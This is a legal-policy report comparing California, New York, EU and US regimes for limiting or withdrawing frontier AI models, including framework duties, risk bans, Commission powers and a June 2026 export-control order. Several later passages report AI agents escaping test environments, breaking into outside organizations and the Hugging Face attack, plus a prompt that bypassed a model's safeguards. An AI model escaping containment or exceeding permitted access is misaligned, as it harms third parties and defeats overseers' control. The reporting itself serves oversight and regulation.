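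### Changing the framework a week before release

Now suppose the developer's framework had a stricter limit, 10 successes in 100. The new model has 40, so it exceeds the limit. The developer raises the limit to 50 on 1 March and releases the model on 8 March.

California's 30-day rule applies here, and New York and Illinois have almost the same one. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must "clearly and conspicuously" publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. The developer in the example therefore has until 31 March, by which time the model will have been on sale for 23 days. No official has to approve the change, and the laws set no standard for the justification. "Our competitors have released similar models" would probably be enough. Inventing a reason would be riskier, since it could violate the ban on false statements.

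If the developer released the model on 8 March and raised the limit on 9 March, it would have broken the framework that applied on the day of release. This gives companies a reason to check their frameworks before a launch, but they can resolve a conflict by changing either the model or the framework.

The change on 1 March might not protect the developer. SB 53 doesn't specify when an amended framework takes effect, and an Attorney General could argue that the old version binds the company until it publishes the new one. The 30-day allowance suggests otherwise, because it would have little purpose if unpublished changes had no effect. A company can avoid the dispute by publishing the new framework and its reasons for the change before the launch.

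A legislature could close this gap by requiring notice before a looser framework takes effect, or by applying the old framework to any model already in testing. None of the three laws does either. They require the company to explain amendments publicly, which may deter changes that would look bad but doesn't give anyone time to stop the release.

### Which document is legally binding

SB 53 penalizes a large developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". On the clearest reading, this is the document the company publishes to satisfy the law. For Anthropic, that would be a compliance document separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. If a duty to delay a model appears only in the voluntary policy, Anthropic could ignore that duty without breaching the framework that SB 53 enforces.

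An Attorney General might reply that the Responsible Scaling Policy also fits the statutory definition, since it too contains protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and that a company therefore couldn't escape a promise by putting it in a document with a different name. This argument has some merit, but accepting it would expose companies to penalties for breaking voluntary promises that go beyond what the law requires, and they might then make fewer of them.

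The ban on false statements is broader than the framework duty. It covers a developer's claims about how it manages catastrophic risk, including claims about documents other than the framework. If Anthropic said it had completed a safety review under its voluntary policy when it hadn't, the state could seek a penalty for the false claim even if it couldn't penalize the missing review.

### Complaints and inquiries in 2026

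SB 53 faced its first public test within six weeks of taking effect, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026).

The dispute was about how autonomous the model was. According to *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), an anonymous blog post from Intelligibberish, OpenAI argued that the extra safeguards applied only to models with a kind of autonomy that its tests hadn't found in this one. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't definitively rule out such autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already led global tests of autonomous work.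 It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release, Fortune reported.

Both sides' arguments show that the framework duty can be hard to enforce. The Attorney General would have to prove both what the framework required and what the model could do, but OpenAI wrote the framework and ran the tests. The Attorney General's office told Fortune only that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". No lawsuit or penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public in 2026.

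In February, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was building an AI accountability program and investigating xAI over sexual images that its chatbot had produced without the subjects' consent, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The xAI investigation concerned a different kind of harm from the one SB 53 covers.

In September, Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The investigation is closer to SB 53's subject, but *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Shopifreaks' summary of a Politico report, doesn't link it to that law. Bonta said he was watching whether AI companies complied with state laws on consumer protection, data security and other matters. When he cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, he also signed a binding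 agreement with the company that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. That agreement may let him act against OpenAI in ways he can't against its competitors.

### California's rules for auditors

In 2024 the governor vetoed SB 53's predecessor, which had a section on third-party audits. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, left audits out of SB 53 but predicted in February 2026 that they could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Two laws signed on 9 September 2026 regulate third-party auditors but do not require any developer to hire one.

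Under SB 813, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risk. The criteria will cover technical skill, conflicts of interest and independence from the company under review. A developer doesn't need such an audit to develop or release a model, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). If someone sues over harm caused by the model, an audit done to a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer might therefore commission one as evidence that it had been careful, though a court could still find against it.

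AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry of auditors, due by 1 January 2029, and a ban from that date on unregistered people selling or conducting audits of AI companies' compliance with state law. Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company they are auditing. The state can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the registry.

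These laws could make a future audit requirement more credible, since an audit is worth little if the company can choose a friendly or incompetent auditor. For now, a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to commission an audit. Even a compulsory audit would leave a permissive framework in place unless the auditor applied a standard other than the company's own.

### Why let the company write the rule?

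The best argument for this design is that legislators don't have to set a limit on a risk they can't measure. Estimates of the same cyber risk have differed more than tenfold, so a statutory limit of, say, 0.2% a year could lead to a dispute about whose estimate to use. Compliance with a published framework is easier to check, at least where the framework describes specific tests and safeguards. The developer can also update the framework as models change, without waiting for legislators to amend the law.

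Anthropic gave similar reasons for supporting SB 53 in 2025. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the company cited the "trust but verify" advice of an expert group that California's governor had convened, and said the law followed it through disclosure instead of prescriptive technical rules. But SB 53 is stronger on disclosure than on verification. Developers only have to describe their approach to using outside assessors, and no state will require an independent check of whether they followed their frameworks until Illinois's audits begin.

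The laws still improve on a purely voluntary system. Companies that had no framework must now write one, and those that quietly ignore theirs risk a penalty. The laws also protect employees who report violations. Bans on false statements make published test results more trustworthy, which helps customers, researchers and other governments even when the release was lawful.

The main objection to these laws is that the company sets its own standard. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that OpenAI's alleged violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He said a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it, and change it when necessary.

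Holding developers to their own frameworks may also discourage clear, strict ones. Vague promises are hard to enforce, so a company that makes clearer and stricter promises takes on more legal risk, and its lawyers have a reason to recommend vaguer wording. New York's requirement for detail discourages vagueness, but a detailed framework can still be permissive.

On 18 November 2026, California's government recommended new AI legislation that would go further, including safety and security standards, ongoing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). If legislators made such standards binding, a developer could no longer meet all its duties just by following its own rules.

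## Laws that would forbid release above a set level of risk

California's legislature passed SB 1047, and New York's passed the original RAISE Act. Both bills barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of a critical harm. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and New York repealed its ban in March 2026.

### What the bills prohibited

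SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and some expensive fine-tuned versions of them. A developer could not make such a model available to customers or the public "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative of it "will cause or materially enable a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties, a term the bill did not quantify, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

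The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) contained a shorter ban: a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" when that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of the same four types or through a model's own criminal conduct.

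Both bans covered internal deployment as well as release. New York defined "deploy" to include using a model, except to train, develop or evaluate it. A company would therefore have been deploying an unreleased model if it let the model run its ordinary software and, apparently, if it used the model to help build a successor. New York later copied the definition in California's SB 53, under which neither use counts as deployment.

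### How a court would decide what is unreasonable

The developer would have made the first judgment. The state's Attorney General could have sued if they disagreed, and a judge would then have decided. No official would have had to approve a release in advance.

Most of the evidence would have come from the developer. Both bills required it to keep its test results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. New York's Attorney General could also demand a nearly unredacted copy of the developer's safety protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. California's bill went further, requiring a yearly independent audit from 2026 and a signed statement from a senior officer assessing the harms the model might cause. But the developer could submit the first statement up to 30 days after release, so California's Attorney General might have learned of a problem only after the model was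 in use.

SB 1047 would have protected employees who told the Attorney General that a model posed an unreasonable risk, even if the company had broken no law. The protections would also have covered contractors who assessed such risks. An earlier version of New York's bill had similar protections, but legislators removed them before passing it.

Either state could act before a disaster by seeking a court injunction, which here would be an order blocking release. New York could also seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one without showing that anyone was hurt. California's main penalty required actual harm or an "imminent risk or threat to public safety". For a first violation, it was capped at 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, which would be $100 million if that computation cost $1 billion.

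The bills left open how much a judge could rely on hindsight. Suppose a developer estimates that its model adds 0.1% a year to the chance of a catastrophe, and six months after release somebody publishes a trick that defeats most of the safeguards and raises the figure to 1%. The state could argue that the weakness, and therefore the risk, existed on the day of release. The developer could reply that "would create" refers to what a competent tester could have foreseen at release. The developer's reading seems more natural, but neither bill limits the court to what was known then. Either way, making a model available is arguably a continuing act, so a developer that kept selling the model after learning of the trick would be in a much weaker position.

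What happens after a model's release wouldn't prove whether the risk had been reasonable. An attack with a one-in-a-thousand chance can still happen, and a model with a 1% yearly risk would probably cause no catastrophe for decades. Even so, a judge hearing a case after a mass poisoning might find it hard to think of the risk as having been small.

### Was the New York ban strict liability?

Gluck listed the New York ban under the heading "Strict Liability" without explaining why. Strict liability normally means that someone is legally responsible for a harm no matter how careful they were.

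The text partly supports the label, because the ban mentions neither knowledge nor care. The same section prohibits a developer from "knowingly" making false statements, so the drafters included a mental element where they wanted one. A developer that tested thoroughly, hired a good red team and still missed a serious flaw could have violated the ban. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, the ban applied to a model that "the developer determines" would create an unreasonable risk. Those words aren't in the bill. They would have changed the ban a great deal, because a developer that never looked for a risk could never have violated it.

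The label is misleading in other respects. Harm was neither necessary for a violation nor enough to prove one, and the bill gave victims no right to sue. The word "unreasonable" also requires a judgment about how much risk is too much, which strict liability does not. A developer's care would have mattered indirectly, because better safeguards lower the risk. "An objective limit on risk" is a more accurate description of the clause, which had no explicit defence for a developer that had been careful but wrong.

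SB 1047's ban was worded much like New York's, but several of the duties alongside it, such as putting safeguards in place before release, required only "reasonable care". The bill listed factors for judging that care, all "relevant but not conclusive": the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risk. A careful developer could have cited these factors in its defence if accused of neglecting its safeguards. It is less clear that they would have helped a developer accused of breaking the ban, which didn't contain the words "reasonable care".

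### One model under both kinds of law

In a hypothetical case, an independent evaluator tests a new model with all its safeguards in place and reports a significant remaining biological risk, about a 1% chance per year that the model will enable an attack killing more than 100 people. The developer's framework sets no maximum risk and permits release if executives conclude that the benefits exceed the risks. The executives decide that faster drug research outweighs the danger, publish the evaluator's finding, and release the model.

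| | Current framework laws | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the release lawful? | Yes | Only if a 1% risk is reasonable | Only if a 1% risk is reasonable |
| What does following the framework prove? | That the developer met its main duty | Some degree of care, but not conclusively | Nothing automatically, though a court could consider it |
| Could a court stop the release under this law? | No | Yes | Yes |
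| Maximum first penalty before any harm | None, because there is no violation | None, unless the release is an imminent risk or threat to public safety | $10 million |

Under the framework laws, the executives have the final say in weighing the benefits. The evaluator's report matters only because the developer must describe its risk assessments honestly. Under either ban, the report would be the state's main evidence, and a judge could reject the executives' conclusion.

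The developer could still argue that the model's benefits justify its risk. Neither bill specified whether benefits count in deciding what is unreasonable, and a court could well decide that they do. The developer could also dispute the 1% figure, since experts' answers can differ tenfold on such estimates. As the party suing, the state would normally have to prove its claim, so uncertainty would help the developer. Under a company policy with a safety margin, the same uncertainty is a reason to withhold the model.

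A court applying SB 1047's factors might treat the published framework as evidence of reasonable care, but the factors conflict here. The developer followed its framework, which counts in its favour, but the framework's quality is doubtful because it would permit release at any level of risk. If most competitors have equally permissive frameworks, the developer's is at least "comparable", so low standards across the industry could make each developer look more careful than it is. Hiring an outside evaluator suggests rigour, but the developer then released the model despite the warning, which suggests it managed the risk poorly.

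New York's original act had no such list. A judge could still have read the framework as a sign of care, or as an admission that the company had planned to accept risks of any size. Developers might therefore have been reluctant to commission frank evaluations that the state could later use against them. SB 1047 partly countered this by giving developers credit for rigorous investigation.

Current laws can sometimes be harsher than a ban. The developer in the earlier example released a model that succeeded in 8 of 100 attempts, though its framework tolerated only 5. If the dangerous information is of little practical use, the risk to the public might be tiny and the release might be lawful under a ban. Current laws could still penalize the developer for breaking its own framework.

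### Vague standards and other people's crimes

A company planning a release wants to know in advance whether it is legal, but "unreasonable risk" sets no numerical limit. Anthropic told Newsom that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 likely outweighed its harms, but Fortune (2024) reported that the company remained wary of "overly broad enforcement". Researchers at Caltech objected that developers would have to show that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe, which they called virtually impossible.

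Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* argues that the Caltech objection misread the bill. At that point SB 1047 required "reasonable assurance", which it expressly distinguished from full or practical certainty. Legislators later replaced that phrase with "reasonable care". In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz defended the change as a move to the common law's default standard, under which nobody has to prove that a product is safe.

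Courts often apply "reasonable care", but usually to familiar activities such as driving, where they have thousands of earlier cases to draw on. No court has decided how much risk of a model helping someone cause a pandemic is acceptable, so the first developer to face trial would have had little to go on. California's bill reduced this problem somewhat because it listed factors for judging reasonable care and told developers to consider industry practice and guidance from standards bodies. New York's bill had no such list, and mentioned industry best practices only as something to account for in the yearly review of a developer's protocol.

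The phrase "ordinary person" was uncertain too. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that such a person could reasonably find elsewhere. *My takes on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that an ordinary person may know very little about technical subjects. If a model helps by explaining jargon that such a person couldn't follow, the exclusion might not apply, and a court would have to ask whether the harm would have happened without the model.

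Critics also objected that the bans would punish developers for what users do. Both bills covered harm that a model "materially enabled", so a terrorist's attack could count. The earlier version of the New York bill counted such an attack if the developer had made it "substantially easier or more likely". The version that passed was much narrower, counting an attack only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in the harm, the attacker's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and a different design or better safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

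These conditions answer much of the objection, because they limit the developer's responsibility to dangers it could have foreseen and done something about. They may even have limited it too much. In the hypothetical case, the chance of an attack is 1% a year, so if "probable" means more likely than not, the attack isn't a probable consequence of the release. On that reading, the ban would hardly ever have applied to misuse by terrorists. A court might have rejected it, since the bill explicitly covered biological weapons, but a developer's lawyers would surely have argued for it. The current New York law uses neither "probable consequence" nor "substantial factor", as Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes, but it also no longer contains the ban that those terms limited.

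In California, the objection was more serious for open-weight models because SB 1047's ban covered derivatives, including copies that other people had modified cheaply. Before publishing the weights, the developer would have had to consider what users could do after removing the safeguards. That is a heavy burden, but the developer could not undo the release later.

### Why neither ban survived

In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom criticized the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous. He did not base the veto on the word "unreasonable".

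That argument supports covering more models, but it is a weak reason to leave the largest without a limit. New York's bill partly addressed it by including smaller models trained on a frontier model's output, if the computation cost more than $5 million. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and no ban. He might care less about coverage in a law that mainly requires disclosure, but his objection can't have been decisive against regulating only large models.

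The bill's co-sponsors replied that waiting was dangerous. In a statement released by the California State Senate (2024), Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" because catastrophic threats might appear quickly. A California State Assembly committee similarly wrote in a later analysis that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if capabilities advanced suddenly.

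Technology groups opposed New York's RAISE Act before it was signed. A coalition letter in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* said the bill would impose "unworkable burdens" and set back innovation in the state and nationally. Andrew Gounardes, its state senate sponsor, had compared the bill's requirements to seatbelts and airbags. In *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025), he also cited OpenAI's warning that its latest model was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices reproduce a known biological threat. The seatbelt comparison fits a malfunctioning model better than one misused by a criminal, but OpenAI's warning directly concerns misuse.

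Kathy Hochul, New York's governor, then proposed replacing the bill's whole text with wording nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislators won back a few stronger provisions, according to City & State New York (2025), but not the ban. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators pass the agreed changes the next year. She signed it a week after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

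In her approval message, she complained that the bill imposed obligations without specifying them adequately, the New York Law Journal (2025) reported. This was a fair criticism of "unreasonable risk", but legislators could have kept the limit and added a list of factors like California's, or let a regulator define the term. The replacement is more specific about what developers must write down, but it lets them decide how much risk is acceptable.

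Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that it removed the prohibition. The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after she signed it. New York therefore banned unreasonably risky frontier models for eight days, unless the repeal applied retroactively.

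## The European Union's power to restrict or withdraw a model

Companies that offer frontier models in the European Union mostly write their own limits on risk, as they do in California. But the European Commission, the EU's executive, can decide that a model is too dangerous even if it is within its developer's limits, and can tell the developer to take it off the European market. The Commission gained this power on 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent developers formal questions but had not publicly restricted or withdrawn a model.

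### The legal duty and the company's limit

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test each model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it fail. They must also "assess and mitigate" the systemic risks that could come from developing, selling or using the model, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

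The European Commission describes systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act's full definition requires a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of foreseeable damage to, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights. The definition doesn't require a minimum number of deaths or a single incident, so the many small frauds that fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk might count in Europe.

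Article 55 doesn't specify how much risk may remain after mitigation. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, gives developers a procedure for deciding. Under Commitment 4 in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code, signatories promise to set acceptance criteria and then decide "whether or not to proceed with the development, the making available on the market" or the use of the model.

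A developer sets those criteria by dividing each systemic risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. It also adds a safety margin, and may proceed only if the risk is acceptable with the margin included. Otherwise it must reduce the risk before proceeding, and restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary.

Suppose a developer's limit is usable help with a known pathogen in 10 of 100 attempts, with a margin of a factor of two. A model that gives usable help in 8 attempts is under the limit, but the margin requires 5 or fewer, so the developer can't release it yet.

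The developer chooses both the 10 and the factor of two. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) discourages weak choices by stating that signatories will often need to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A company would struggle to defend a crude test when its competitors had a better one. The principle helps more in judging a company's methods than in judging how much risk it accepts.

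Even so, the Code is stricter than some signatories' own policies. Anthropic's policy includes no general duty to stop, but the Code commits the company not to proceed if it judges the risk unacceptable.

### What signing the Code changes

Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Elon Musk's company, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

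The Code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with Article 55, which is binding. A developer that doesn't follow the Code or a European technical standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Meta therefore has the same duty as OpenAI but has to make its own case for compliance. If it relied on the "uniquely enable" condition in its framework, the Commission would have to decide whether a test of marginal risk can satisfy Article 55, which doesn't mention what other models can do.

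Signing can also affect a penalty, because the Commission must take a developer's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

Following the Code doesn't guarantee that a release is lawful. California's law would have allowed the release in the earlier chemical-weapon example, where the framework set a limit of 50 successes in 100 and the model had 40. In Europe, the Commission could conclude that a limit of 50 doesn't mitigate the risk and act against the model. Loosening the limit a week before launch wouldn't protect the developer either, because the Commission can assess the danger itself as well as whether the developer kept its commitments.

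### From a request for information to a recall

| Step | When the Commission can take it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | It needs the information to assess compliance, or its scientific panel makes a substantiated request | Supply complete and correct answers by the deadline |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | The information is insufficient to assess compliance, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk | Give access to the model |
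| Request mitigation (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level | Strengthen the safeguards |
| Request restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Limit or end the model's availability |

The European Commission's text of *Article 91* requires each information request to state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for misleading answers. If the answers don't show whether the developer complies, the AI Office can test the model after consulting a board of national representatives. Under Article 92, the Commission can ask for access to the source code and appoint independent experts to do the testing. An alert from the scientific panel, a group of outside experts who advise the AI Office, can also prompt an evaluation.

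In the pathogen example, the developer reported 8 successes in 100 attempts. Suppose the Commission asks for the red team's records, finds they are not detailed enough to check, and sends its own experts, who succeed in 30 of 100 attempts. That result could well justify a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission could then request better filters and, if those would take months to build, ask the developer to withdraw the model until they were ready.

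The Commission would need less proof to restrict or withdraw a model than California would have needed under SB 1047, because the Commission makes the initial decision itself, while California would have had to persuade a judge. A court reviews the Commission's decision only if the developer sues, so uncertainty about the level of risk helps the developer less than it would have under SB 1047.

Under Article 93, the Commission needs an evaluation before it can request mitigation of a systemic risk. The article lists restriction, withdrawal and recall separately, subject only to the general condition that they be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, this means the Commission could request a recall without the evaluation it would need to request a mitigation such as a better filter. A court would probably still demand strong evidence for a recall because EU law requires measures to be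 proportionate.

These measures are mandatory, even though they are called "requests". Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for ignoring one. A request to withdraw a model therefore works much like a blocking order enforced by a fine.

A developer can avoid a formal request by negotiating. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can then make these binding and close the case. For example, if a company promised to keep its agents off the internet during cyber tests, the Commission could make that promise a legal obligation, which the company couldn't drop by rewriting its policy.

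Article 94 of the Act gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Under those rules, a company gets at least ten working days to comment before an authority imposes a measure, except in urgent cases. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer could probably also go to court to challenge a request to withdraw a model, since ignoring the request is punishable.

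### The Commission's first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in dealings with the office, gives it as 24 August. In one set of requests, the office asked developers of leading models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor use after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

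The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. It isn't public whether the AI Office also asked developers how much risk they accept, which it would need to know to check compliance with the Code's rule on release.

On 11 September, after a series of incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission was also building its own secure environments to test the most advanced models (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026).

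One of those incidents showed how much the AI Office depends on companies to report problems. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, which distributes software packages. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* noted that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required OpenAI to report that attack but might not require a report of the next such incident.

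In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins at outside organizations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called this the first enforcement test of the rules. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The office received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (KultureGeek).

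In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month but might wait until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could end in a fine, a request for measures, or neither.

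### Can the Commission stop a release in advance?

No developer needs the Commission's approval to release a model. Before launch, the developer decides under the Code whether to release it, and the Commission can intervene only if the Act covers unreleased models. Lawyers and officials disagree about whether it does.

The Act's text supports both sides of the question of whether its duties apply before a model reaches the market. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and the Commission says the duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). But the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market (IAPP, *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*). Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the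 Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase".

Commission officials have taken a middle position. One said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, Regnier similarly said the Commission could enforce the law from the testing phase if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market.

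On this view, if two developers ran equally dangerous tests with equally poor isolation, the Commission could act only against the one whose model escaped. The threat of action might still make developers more careful, but the Commission couldn't stop a dangerous test before something went wrong.

A company's internal use of a finished model may be easier for the EU to regulate. The Act normally exempts a model that a company uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. That exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview before its announcement might therefore count as placing the model on the market, though it's unclear whether use by engineers in the United States has enough connection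 with the EU.

The Commission may not have time to act before a model's release, even if it has the power. OpenAI released Astra four weeks after it first suspected that the model was Critical in cybersecurity. If the Commission's formal proceedings over the Hugging Face attack began in January, that would be about six months after the attack. The Commission could move faster in an emergency, because the structured dialogue is optional and the Act allows urgent measures. But to act before release, it would still need evidence about a model that only the developer and its chosen testers had seen.

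Getting that evidence has already been difficult. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that in spring 2026 OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model. The Commission had no access to Anthropic's Mythos, and said it would use the powers it would gain in August to obtain access if necessary. The June export-control order then helped delay the Commission's tests for months, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. The AI Office can fine a US company that refuses access, but the company might face a worse penalty at home if it complies.

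The office also has only about 125 staff, and the unit that uses these powers had 36 people in July, according to The Next Web. Benifei says staffing is nowhere near enough for the risks involved. Only a few companies make the most capable models, and a unit of 36 could plausibly investigate one or two models closely, but it couldn't examine every major release before launch.

Even a successful withdrawal would apply only to the EU market, so a criminal elsewhere could still use the model to attack a European hospital. It also would not remove copies of open weights that people had already downloaded. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the offending model and now uses a different one. He suggested that regulators spell out which safeguards they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a company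 has fixed the problem. Such a requirement could also apply to the company's next model.

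## The US export-control order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States has no law designed for withdrawing dangerous AI models, but in June 2026 a government order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, three days after releasing them. The order relied on export-control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign adversaries.

### From launch to shutdown

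Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers helped Anthropic look for ways around Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government then approved the release, according to a person close to the company quoted in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, in the Miami Herald, 2026).

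Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that barred it from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company didn't comply. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says Anthropic was given 90 minutes. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone within hours.

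| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Open to the public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26–30 June | Off for all customers | Returning to US organizations on a government-approved list |
| From 1 July | Open to the public worldwide | The same US organizations, with wider access under discussion |

### How a prompt became an export

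The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports need a licence. Its rules cover goods that leave the country and controlled technology given to a foreign national inside the United States, which BIS calls a "deemed export". A foreign national is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. If an engineer in California gives restricted chip designs to an Indian colleague in the same office, that counts as an export to India.

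Lutnick's order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The June letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

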